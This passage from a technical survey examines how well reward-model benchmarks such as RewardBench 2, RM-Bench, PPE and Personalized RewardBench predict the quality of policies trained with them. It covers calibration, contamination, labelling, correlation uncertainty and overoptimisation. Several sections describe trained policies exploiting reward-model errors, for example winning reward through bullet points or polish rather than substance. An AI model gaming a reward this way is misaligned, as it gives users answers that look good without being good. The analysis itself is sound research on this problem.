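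Among results published up to mid-2026, the highest appears to be 86.5%, which *Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025) reported for its own reward model with 8 billion parameters. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) reported 85.1%, also for its own system. That system used a general-purpose language model, rather than a trained reward model, to grade each answer against a checklist written for that prompt and give it an overall mark. Programs checked constraints such as word limits. Without the checklists and programs, the same language model scored 80.0%.

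Some domains have so few items that an overall score near 86% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the order of these two systems is uncertain. Other published averages may not be comparable. *VERA* (2026) has its judges only select an answer on the Ties items, whereas the official Ties score also depends on the gaps between scores. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, develops its judge on 500 of the other items, and tests it on the remaining 1,263.

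An average score can also hide a large drop in one domain. *VERA* presents a method for adapting a language model to work as a judge. With this method, Safety accuracy fell from 81% to 50% at 8 billion parameters, although scores in the five other domains rose at both model sizes tested.

### Choosing one answer out of four

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen answer above any given rejected answer with probability 0.8. On a benchmark of pairs, its accuracy is 80%. To get a four-answer item right, it has to win three such comparisons. If they were independent, the probability would be:

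0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The three comparisons are not independent, because the chosen answer has the same score in each. If r̂ underrates that answer, several rejected answers may well score higher. A model that assigns random scores gets each comparison right half the time, so independence would imply an accuracy of 12.5%, but it picks the right answer 25% of the time. Prompts also differ in difficulty, and a model that misinterprets a question is likely to get more than one comparison wrong.

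Because the mistakes cluster on the same items, accuracy on four-answer items is usually higher than 51%. If r̂'s errors in scoring the answers are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and the three rejected answers are equally good, 80% accuracy on pairs corresponds to 61% on four-answer items. Without such assumptions, we know only that accuracy on four-answer items is between 40%, if no item contains more than one mistake, and 80%, if every item with a mistake contains three.

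Judges show a similar drop on RMB, a benchmark with both pairs and longer lists of answers. According to *RM-OPD* (2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the right answer in 77.7% of the pairs but 59.7% of the lists.

The format doesn't explain all of the difference between the two RewardBenches. INF-ORM scored 95.0% on the first and 76.5% on the second. A model that wins 95% of comparisons must get at least 85% of four-answer items right, even if each mistake falls on a different item, so the new questions must also be harder for it.

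### The size of the gaps

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 also tests the gaps between them, with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has several correct answers. A reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also gets credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct ones.

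Suppose r̂ gives red 3.0, green 2.6, blue 2.5 and brown 2.4. The order is right, but red and blue, which are both correct, differ by 0.5 points, while blue and the incorrect answer, brown, differ by only 0.1. A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from blue to red than by correcting brown to blue.

INF-ORM scores 76.5% overall on RewardBench 2, and a smaller model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B, scores 75.5%. On Ties, however, Malik and colleagues report 86.2% for INF-ORM and 67.4% for the smaller model. The overall scores are still close because the smaller model does better on Focus, Math and several other domains.

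### Style and length

A reward model can get many items right by giving higher scores to long, neatly formatted answers, if the chosen answers tend to look like that. RM-Bench separates correctness from presentation by varying the style and length of correct and incorrect answers. In its easy comparisons the correct answer is more polished, in the normal ones both have the same style, and in the hard ones the incorrect answer is more polished. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a reward model rewards substance over style.

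*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces these scores for several reward models:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first two models are about equally accurate when the responses don't differ in style. But on the hard comparisons, the first does worse than guessing, so polish sways it more than correctness does. Its overall score of 75.3% on RewardBench 2 doesn't reveal this problem. The third model, which scored 86.5% on RewardBench 2, shows much less of this weakness.

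### Differences between users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks the answer that suits a particular user as better, whereas ordinary benchmarks mark one answer as better for everyone. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user, about art and entertainment, lifestyle, or society and culture. Each question has a list of about five points that the user wants the answer to cover.

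The language model Gemini-3-Flash wrote both answers. It was given the list when writing the chosen answer and told to avoid the listed points when writing the rejected one. Human raters then scored the answers from 1 to 5. On the society questions, the chosen answers averaged 4.93 for covering the user's points, and the rejected ones averaged 1.49.

Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. When Ma and colleagues gave the model the user's list, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the labels are consistent with the lists.

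The 75.94% doesn't show how well the model adapts to users, because the model judged the answers without any information about the users. If two users ask the same question but want opposite things, its scores are the same for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. Its accuracy depends on how often a user wants what most people like. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to this overlap, and give the example of a user who asks how to talk to a supervisor and wants advice close to ordinary professional good sense.

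Differences in general quality may also have helped. On the society questions, raters gave the chosen answers 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30, although the researchers say the answers in each pair are equally good apart from the user's preferences. Style may be another clue. On the art questions, a classifier using only the frequencies of 150 common words, such as "the" and "of", identified the chosen answer 65.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for GPT-5.1. The classifier had the advantage of training on other pairs from the same benchmark.

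Ma and colleagues also tested reward models with information about the user. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered accuracy. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when a separate model first used those questions to guess which points the user would want covered. A benchmark of how well reward models adapt to users should give them this kind of information.

### Rewording

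A good reward model should still prefer the same answer when both answers are reworded but keep their meaning. ReWordBench tests this by adding typos and paraphrases to RewardBench items. Ma and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase every answer in their own benchmark. Across six reward models, the largest change in accuracy was a fall of 2.1 percentage points, from 65.8% to 63.7%. That is close to the 3-point fall in agreement that Revel and colleagues measured when they reworded Anthropic's preference data.

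Such small changes don't show that the individual judgements are stable, because accuracy would stay the same if paraphrasing turned 10% of the items from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. An evaluator should also count the items on which the preferred answer changes. The baseline in this check is puzzling, since one model starts from 62.0% here but averages 68.5% in the paper's main results.

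### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities implied by its scores match how often people choose each answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of 1.39 between two answers implies that 80% of people prefer the higher-scoring one. Evaluators can collect pairs with a gap near 1.39 and check whether people chose the higher-scoring answer about 80% of the time. They can do the same for other gap sizes and average the errors.

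Accuracy can't replace this check because it depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. Doubling all of a calibrated model's scores would widen the gap of 1.39 to 2.77 and raise the implied probability from 80% to 94%, an error of 14 points, without changing the ranking. Zhang and colleagues found a related fault in the reward models they tested, which had similar score gaps whether or not annotators agreed.

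Personalized RewardBench shows that a language model can rank answers almost exactly as people do and still rate them quite differently. A language model with access to each user's list rated the same answers as the human raters and preferred the same answer in 97.5% of the pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the chosen answers an average of 0.97 and the rejected ones 0.12, while the language model gave them 0.86 and 0.39. Its average gap was little more than half as large as theirs. The benchmark's accuracy figures don't reflect this difference, which concerns the calibration of ratings rather than of probabilities.

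### Contamination

A benchmark score can overstate a reward model's quality if the training data contain material from the test. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that 5,402 of the 80,000 answer pairs in its training set overlapped with prompts in RewardBench, according to a script that looks for shared runs of text. The developers removed all but 445 of these pairs and retrained their reward models. The overall scores did not fall, and those for safety and reasoning rose.

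The overlap had apparently not inflated the scores. A shared prompt may have little effect if the answers differ, and other pairs in the training set may have taught the model the same things. The experiment does not test a subtler form of contamination, in which developers choose training data or settings to raise the benchmark score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two RewardBenches were less closely related for other developers' reward models than for the ones they had trained themselves, and they suspect that some developers had optimised for the first benchmark.

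*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) adds that RewardBench and RM-Bench contain AI-generated data, which makes contamination a concern. Developers often train reward models on answers from the same popular language models, so training and test sets can contain very similar text even if no one copied an item. RewardBench 2 reduced this risk by using unreleased prompts, but that protection weakens once developers can download them.

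### Who decided which answer is better?

In many benchmarks, researchers label an answer as preferred or rejected according to how it was produced. This makes labels easy to obtain, but it can give a reward model an unintended clue. The mathematics pairs in the first RewardBench match a correct solution written by a person with an incorrect one written by a language model. A reward model could in principle get these right by recognising human writing, without checking the mathematics.

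*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts agree with labels fixed in this way. In this cognitive behavioural therapy benchmark, the preferred reply is always the original counsellor's. Language models wrote the rejected replies under instructions to include subtle faults, such as not listening to the client. Three licensed practitioners judged 200 of the pairs and preferred the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. Their agreement supports the labels, but a reward model could still use differences in style to identify the preferred reply.

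A benchmark can also mark one answer as correct where reasonable people disagree. In one RewardBench 2 item, a user asks for instructions for building a tattoo gun at home. The benchmark counts a refusal that mentions the risk of infection as correct and three answers with instructions as wrong. Someone who thinks adults should get this information, along with advice on hygiene, would disagree. Malik and colleagues left out several kinds of request on which opinions about refusals vary, but the remaining items still measure agreement with a particular set of rules.

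A language model that supplies labels may share the mistakes of the reward model under test, just as a gold reward model may. For the factuality items, GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of each four, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. Claude had therefore picked the labelled answer in every item they kept, but it scored only 73.3% on factuality when Malik and colleagues tested it on the finished benchmark. The instructions in that test were different, and Claude had to pick the best answer or rate each one from 1 to 10. So some of the labels may depend on how the researchers phrased the question.

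A reward model's score can also depend on which language models wrote the benchmark's answers. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from the language model they were built on, or from closely related models, higher than other reward models did. A benchmark with answers from only one family of models could therefore favour or penalise some reward models for reasons unrelated to quality.

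Benchmarks don't all rank reward models in the same order, so it matters who decided on the preferred answers. Malik and colleagues scored 17 of their own reward models on several benchmarks, including a set of real users' choices assembled by Frick and colleagues. The correlation between scores on RewardBench 2 and on the users' choices was 0.89. But three of the 17 models were deliberately trained on reversed preferences and did badly on every benchmark. Without them, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.46. The other 14 models all matched between 59.5% and 63.5% of the users' choices, a range so narrow that chance probably accounts for part of the drop. Among reasonably good reward models, a higher score on RewardBench 2 is weak evidence of closer agreement with what users choose.

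## Do reward-model scores predict how good the trained policy will be?

A developer who picks the reward model with the highest benchmark score assumes it will also produce the best policy. To test this, researchers score several reward models, obtain a policy from each, judge the policies, and compute the correlation between the reward models' scores and the policies' results. They use either Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the results follow a straight line, or Spearman's, which measures how closely the two rankings agree. Published correlations between reward-model accuracy and policy quality range from about 0.2 to almost 0.9.

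### Ten reward models that take turns as the truth

Wen and colleagues, who proposed the computable substitute for regret, trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 112,000 preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each model. They used each model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They measured a proxy's accuracy as the share of RewardBench pairs that it ordered the same way as the gold model.

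They used each reward model to pick the best of 1,280 answers and to train a policy by PPO without a KL penalty. Their substitute for regret, the normalised drop ratio (NDR), is the gain in gold score from following the proxy divided by the gain from following the gold model, so higher is better despite the name. The ratio is negative when following the proxy lowers the gold score. For example, if the starting policy scores 1.0, the gold-trained policy 3.0 and the proxy-trained policy 0.6, the ratio is −0.2.

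The Spearman correlation between accuracy and NDR was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak and found that reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. They also ranked the policy from the most accurate reward model against the others, and the average of 1 divided by its rank was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO. Always ranking second would give 0.5, and choosing a reward model at random would give about 0.3.

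Accuracy could not have predicted NDR perfectly even with unlimited test pairs. Accuracy only counts how often the gold model and the proxy agree, so it stays the same when the two swap roles. The swap generally changes NDR, so the same accuracy can correspond to two different NDR values.

The researchers repeated the PPO experiment with KL penalties. The Spearman correlation was 0.48 with no penalty, 0.50 with a penalty of 0.01, 0.67 at 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.10. They suggest that a moderate penalty makes training more stable and so easier to predict. But over the same range, the average reciprocal rank of the policy from the most accurate reward model fell from 0.52 to 0.38. The main experiment also used no penalty and the same ten reward models, yet its correlation was 0.61 rather than 0.48. If a repeat can shift the correlation by 0.13, the apparent benefit of a penalty may be partly chance.

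### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy did not consistently predict policy quality better when the test answers came from the model to be optimised. When they replaced the RewardBench answers with answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their starting policy, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

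The quality of the answers in the test pairs mattered more. The researchers ranked many answers to each prompt by gold score and built pairs from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-n when the pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one, and the outcome of PPO when they compared a very good answer with a middling one. The researchers attribute this difference to PPO changing the policy more, so that it ends up writing answers near the top of the ranking and the reward model has to tell good answers from very good ones.

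The choice of prompts also mattered. With best-of-n, the outcome on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics pairs, but at only 0.24 with accuracy on code pairs. This pattern disappeared under PPO, where mathematics accuracy predicted the mathematics outcome less well (0.15) than safety accuracy did (0.31). PPO trains one policy on all the prompts at once, so what it learns from one kind of prompt can affect its answers to another. As GPT-4o rewrote a larger share of the test prompts, the Spearman correlation for PPO fell steadily, but rewording them without changing their meaning lowered the correlation for best-of-n only slightly.

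Testing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. The best of the other ranking measures reached 0.68 and 0.69. These gains are no larger than the variation that came from drawing different test answers. For a fixed total number of answers, adding answers to each prompt was generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. But ranking five answers requires more comparisons from annotators. When the researchers fixed the number of comparisons and simulated annotators who make mistakes, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n, up to a point, but made no significant difference for PPO.

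Calibration error barely predicted the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06. Calibration depends on the scale of the scores, which has no effect on best-of-n and should matter little to PPO without a KL penalty, so these low correlations do not show that calibration is useless.

### Working out the lost reward from accuracy

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Wen and colleagues used its simplest version, the regressional Goodhart effect, to calculate how accuracy should relate to the policy's true gain. They assume that the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise z:

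r̂ = r* + z

An answer with a very high r̂ is usually a good answer that also got lucky noise. If r* and z both follow normal distributions around 0, with standard deviations σᵣ and σ, then an answer that scores c on r̂ is worth d × c on average, where:

d = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ²)

If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, d is 0.5, and a policy that gains 4 points on r̂ gains 2 points of true reward.

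The same assumptions determine the accuracy. For two random answers, the reward model gets the order wrong when the difference in noise outweighs the true difference. The paper expresses this probability as an integral and solves it numerically, but a standard identity for normal variables gives a simple formula:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

In this idealised case, an accuracy of 65% corresponds to a d of 0.21, 75% to 0.50, and 85% to 0.79, so a developer could work out the expected loss from accuracy alone. Because d is always positive, the true reward would also keep rising as the policy optimised harder, though more slowly than the score.

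In the experiments, several combinations of gold model and proxy lay far from the predicted curve. With the reward model trained on unflipped labels as gold, the gold score hardly ever dropped as best-of-n chose from more answers. With the one trained on 15% flipped labels as gold, the score eventually declined for nearly all the proxies, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first case. Independent normal noise cannot cause such a decline. The reward models' errors must depend on the answers, so that stronger selection finds answers on which the proxy is especially wrong.

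### Policies judged by people

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a reward model judged the policies. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes a test with human judges. The benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), is the one Frick and colleagues built from users' choices on Chatbot Arena, which LMArena runs.

The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each of nine public reward models picked preferred and rejected answers from these, and the researchers used DPO to train a separate policy on each reward model's picks. Users of Chatbot Arena then compared answers from the nine policies and three unaltered language models without knowing which was which. LMArena calculated a score for each policy from their 12,190 votes.

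The table shows two of the possible predictors, both measured on hard prompts. Accuracy is the share of users' individual choices that the reward model matched. The ranking correlation measures how closely the reward model's overall ranking of 20 language models matches the users' ranking.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Ranking correlation | Policy's Arena score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
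| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| *None (starting model)* | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

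Of the measures LMArena tested, accuracy on users' choices best predicted how good the trained policy would be. On hard prompts, this accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the policies' Arena scores. The correlation between a reward model's ranking of language models and users' ranking did not help predict policy quality. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 language models almost exactly as users did, but it matched the fewest individual choices, and the policy trained on it scored slightly below the starting model. A policy trains on scores for single answers, so it is exposed to errors that can cancel out when a reward model's scores are averaged over thousands of prompts.

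LMArena got an even higher correlation, 0.80, by judging each reward model mainly on its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. The proposed explanation is that the policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted the Arena scores less well than accuracy on users' choices did, and mathematics was the most useful single subject. When LMArena adjusted the votes for style, the correlations for users' choices fell slightly, while those for checkable questions did not change. Accuracy on users' choices apparently predicted the scores partly because both reflected a taste for certain styles.

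The policies also differed little in the votes. The best policy scored 44 points above the worst, which means that users would prefer it in about 56% of comparisons between the two. Four of the nine policies scored below the model they started from, though by less than the margin of error.

### The plateau under PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results for best-of-n and PPO, using Tulu 3 8B SFT as the starting policy for both. For best-of-n, this model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven test sets, which covered skills such as mathematics, coding, factual question answering and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the answers selected with it was 0.87. Factuality was the most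 predictive benchmark domain. Focus and Ties were less predictive, perhaps because none of the seven test sets directly measures the skills they involve.

PPO takes much more compute, so the PPO experiment used only 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a model trained by DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies. But reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies about as good as the DPO model, so choosing a higher-scoring one within that range would have made little difference.

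Some high-scoring reward models did much worse than this when the reward model and the policy had different origins, as when a reward model built on Llama 3.1 Instruct trained the Tulu policy. Both started from the same Llama 3.1 base model, but their developers trained it further in different ways. Performance also fell when the reward model had learned only from the Skywork preference data but PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. The effect of origin persisted under a weaker KL penalty. Other benchmarks were similarly poor at predicting the PPO results.

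Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers using PPO to train a new reward model, starting from their own language model and following the top reward model's recipe, rather than simply download the top model.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Accuracy may also fail to predict how good the trained policy will be because a reward model can choose the right answer for a bad reason. Generative reward models write out their reasoning before naming the better answer, while ordinary reward models give only a score. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked this reasoning as well as the choice.

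In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and offers advice in a bulleted list, while the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. The reward model correctly scores the sympathetic answer higher, but only because bullet points are easier to read. A policy trained on these scores could earn its reward by adding bullet points.

Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each pair in three test sets, using annotators' comments where available. Gemini-3-Pro then judged whether each reward model's reasoning identified the same decisive difference as the reference. The fidelity score is the share of pairs on which the reward model's choice and reasoning are both right. On 53 pairs that people also judged, Gemini-3-Pro's verdicts agreed well with theirs (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

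A reward model's accuracy may not predict how good the trained policy will be if the reasons behind its choices are faulty. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy on all three test sets, for example 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3. But on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave faulty reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers used each reward model to train a Qwen3-8B policy by PPO, with a reward of +1 when the reward model preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, the performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

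Across all the reward models tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the policies' average score on eight benchmarks, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The paper does not state the number of reward models, but using seven reproduces its correlations. The table also shows the correlations without RRM-32B.

| Test set | Accuracy, all seven | Fidelity, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
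|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Without RRM-32B, fidelity still predicts policy quality better than accuracy does, but accuracy no longer looks like a weak predictor. There is no good reason to exclude RRM-32B, since an evaluation should detect reward models that ruin the policy. However, most of the evidence against accuracy here comes from one training run.

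The evidence for fidelity also has a weakness. The other six reward models are the untrained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B and two trained versions of each. One version was trained only to make the right choice, and the other, which Lai and colleagues propose, was also trained to give the right reasons. The proposed version had the highest fidelity and produced the best policy at both sizes. This is good evidence for the training method, but it leaves open whether fidelity would predict policy quality as well among reward models not trained for it. Fidelity also can't be measured for the many reward models that output only a score.

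### Predicting policies for individual users

Ma and colleagues ran a similar test for Personalized RewardBench, using six reward models and a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger language model judged the policy's answers against each user's list of points. The Spearman correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark and the policy's score was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Accuracy on two older sets of personalised preferences was less predictive, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

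Under both methods, InternLM2-7B, the most accurate of the six reward models on the benchmark, led to the best policy, but InternLM2-1.8B, the least accurate, led to the second best. Without InternLM2-1.8B, the Spearman correlations would rise to 0.70 and 0.90. The paper calls accuracy on its benchmark a faithful predictor of the policy, partly because another ranking measure, NDCG, came to 0.92 and 0.93. But NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking, and a random order of six reward models would average about 0.70.

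The PPO results were erratic. The policy trained on one Skywork reward model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.02 on society questions, where the untrained policy scored 0.14. Two of the six PPO policies scored lower on average than the untrained one. With training this unstable, even an excellent benchmark could only roughly predict how good a policy would be.

### Why the results differ

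| Study | Reward models | Range | Policy obtained by | Judge of the policy | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | One base model, different shares of flipped labels | Best-of-1,280; PPO | Gold reward model | 0.75; 0.61 |
| LMArena | 9 | 57–67% on hard prompts | DPO | Users' votes | 0.71 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Wide | Best-of-16 | Seven test sets | 0.87 |
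| Malik and colleagues | 17 | Plateau from 49.8 to 68.5 | PPO | Nine test sets | Levels off |
| Lai and colleagues | Apparently 7 | 73–76% on HelpSteer3 | PPO | Eight benchmarks | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 54–71% | Best-of-16; PPO | Language model with the user's list | 0.26; 0.37 |

A correlation depends on how much the reward models differ from one another. Suppose that accuracy and policy quality follow a straight line with some scatter, and that their correlation is r. If a second study draws its reward models from a narrower range, with a spread k times as large, the correlation becomes:

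r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

With r = 0.87 and k = 1/3, this gives 0.51, although accuracy is just as informative as before. The difference in range alone could therefore explain much of the gap between Malik and colleagues' best-of-n result and Lai and colleagues' result, where accuracy on HelpSteer3 varied by only 3.4 percentage points. Similarly, Wen and colleagues found a much lower correlation among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among reward models of different sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They suspect that the models in the first group were too similar to each other.

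The optimiser also matters. Best-of-n uses the reward model only to rank answers from a fixed language model, which is close to what an accuracy benchmark tests. PPO keeps producing new answers in response to the scores, so it can find errors that the benchmark does not cover. LMArena's DPO experiment is closer to best-of-n, because each reward model scored only answers that the starting model had already written. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a reward model performs under heavy optimisation, and LMArena notes that other measures may be more helpful for methods with a higher risk of over-optimisation.

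In the PPO experiments, how well the reward model matched the policy may have mattered more than how accurate it was. Wen and colleagues' reward models all came from the same language model as the policy, which avoids the problem Malik and colleagues found when the two have different origins. These reward models also differed only in random label noise, while public reward models have different biases. Both choices should make the policy's quality easier to predict than it would be in practice.

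It is also easier to predict how good a policy will be when the same source labels the benchmark and judges the policy. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the same gold model did both, and in LMArena's experiment, users of the same website did both. Lai and colleagues judged policies on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks as well as on general conversation, and a reward model can match people's preferences without making a policy better at mathematics. Ma and colleagues used the same users' lists for both, but a strong language model wrote the benchmark answers and a very weak one wrote the answers in the policy tests, and a reward model that is good at comparing polished answers may be bad at comparing poor ones.

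The choice of checkpoint may explain some of the plateau. Malik and colleagues tried various training settings and reported the best checkpoint for each reward model. The reported score for a policy that improved and later collapsed would therefore be its peak score, which makes good and bad reward models look more alike.

### How uncertain is a correlation over nine or ten models?

The usual way to calculate a margin of error for a correlation r over n reward models is to transform it so that its errors are roughly normal:

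z = ½ log((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with standard error 1 / √(n − 3)

LMArena's correlation of 0.71 across nine reward models gives a z of 0.89, with a standard error of 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.09 to 1.69, which converts back to correlations from 0.09 to 0.93. Accuracy on users' choices could therefore be anywhere from nearly useless to excellent for predicting how good the trained policy will be. The next table gives approximate intervals for the other studies.

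| Result | Reward models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-n | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Wen and colleagues, best-of-n | 10 | 0.75 | 0.23 to 0.94 |
| Wen and colleagues, PPO | 10 | 0.61 | −0.03 to 0.90 |
| Lai and colleagues, accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues, fidelity on HelpSteer3 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
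| Ma and colleagues, best-of-n | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Ma and colleagues, PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |

The intervals for accuracy overlap so much that the smaller studies may not conflict. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the reward models as independent when several share a developer or a base model. Wen and colleagues' 90 combinations don't solve this problem, since they come from only ten reward models and the ten policies trained on them.

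Measuring each reward model or policy more precisely would hardly help, because the main uncertainty is whether reward models beyond the six that Ma and colleagues tested would follow the same pattern. LMArena's policy scores have margins of error of about 10 points, which is small compared with the 44 points between the best and worst policies. Ma and colleagues measured each reward model's accuracy to within about 3 percentage points and conclude from this that their rankings are robust, but that margin applies only to those six models.

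Searching for the best predictor also raises the risk of finding a correlation by chance. In its main comparison, LMArena tested 74 combinations of measure and category on the same nine policies. Even if none of them were related to policy quality, we would expect about two to have a correlation above 0.67 by chance. The 0.80 for the weakest categories came from a further search like this, so it needs to be confirmed on new reward models.

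Estimating a correlation of 0.6 to within about 0.1 would take around 190 reward models. That is feasible for best-of-n, where all the reward models can score the same set of answers. PPO would require around 190 training runs, or several times that many if researchers repeated each run to average out random variation.

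## Why can a more accurate reward model train a worse policy?

Testing more reward models would make these correlations more precise, but accuracy still wouldn't fully predict how good the policy will be. Accuracy is an average over many pairs of answers, while training can push the policy towards the few answers that the reward model badly overrates.

### One error among 100 answers

Suppose a policy gives 100 different answers to a prompt, all equally often, with true rewards from 1 to 100. Reward model A ranks the worst answer first and orders the other 99 correctly. It misorders only the 99 pairs that include the worst answer, out of 4,950 pairs in total, so its accuracy is 98%. Reward model B orders the best 50 answers correctly and ranks them above the rest, but reverses the order of the worst 50. It misorders 1,225 pairs, so its accuracy is 75%.

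If training continues until the policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, the policy trained on model A will always give the worst answer, and the one trained on model B will always give the best.

With best-of-n, the harm depends on n, as it did with the ocean answer. Model A picks the worst answer with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| n | Chance that A picks the worst answer | Average true reward, model A | Average true reward, model B |
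|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| 9 | 9% | 82.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 | 15% | 80.8 | 94.6 |
| 100 | 63% | 37.0 | 99.4 |

Under model A, average true reward rises until n is about 9, then falls even though the score on r̂ keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. At n = 4, a developer would hardly notice a difference between the two models.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculated how much each part of the ranking matters when a KL penalty λ limits training. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting policy's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r̂/λ). They assume that both the true rewards and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If t(u) is the true reward of the answer that r̂ scores u, the trained policy's average true reward is:

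∫₀¹ t(u) e^(u/λ) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/λ) du

With λ = 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of answers gets 63% of the weight and the bottom-scoring half gets less than 1%. In the calculations, reversing the order of only the best answers did little harm while the policy stayed close to its starting point, but ruined the policy once it had moved further away. A reward model that ranked only the best 10% correctly came close to the ideal result at moderate KL divergence. The calculations assume that answers of equal quality get equal scores, so they leave out errors that favour a feature such as length.

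Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model uses to score answers. GPT-4.1 refined each rubric by looking for differences between two answers. On general prompts, the trained policy beat a stronger model 33.5% of the time when GPT-4.1 had compared good answers and 36.8% when it had compared excellent ones. With four varied pairs of excellent answers, the policy won 39.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 also judged the policies, so the higher win rates show better agreement with GPT-4.1, not necessarily with people.

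### When the policy leaves the training data

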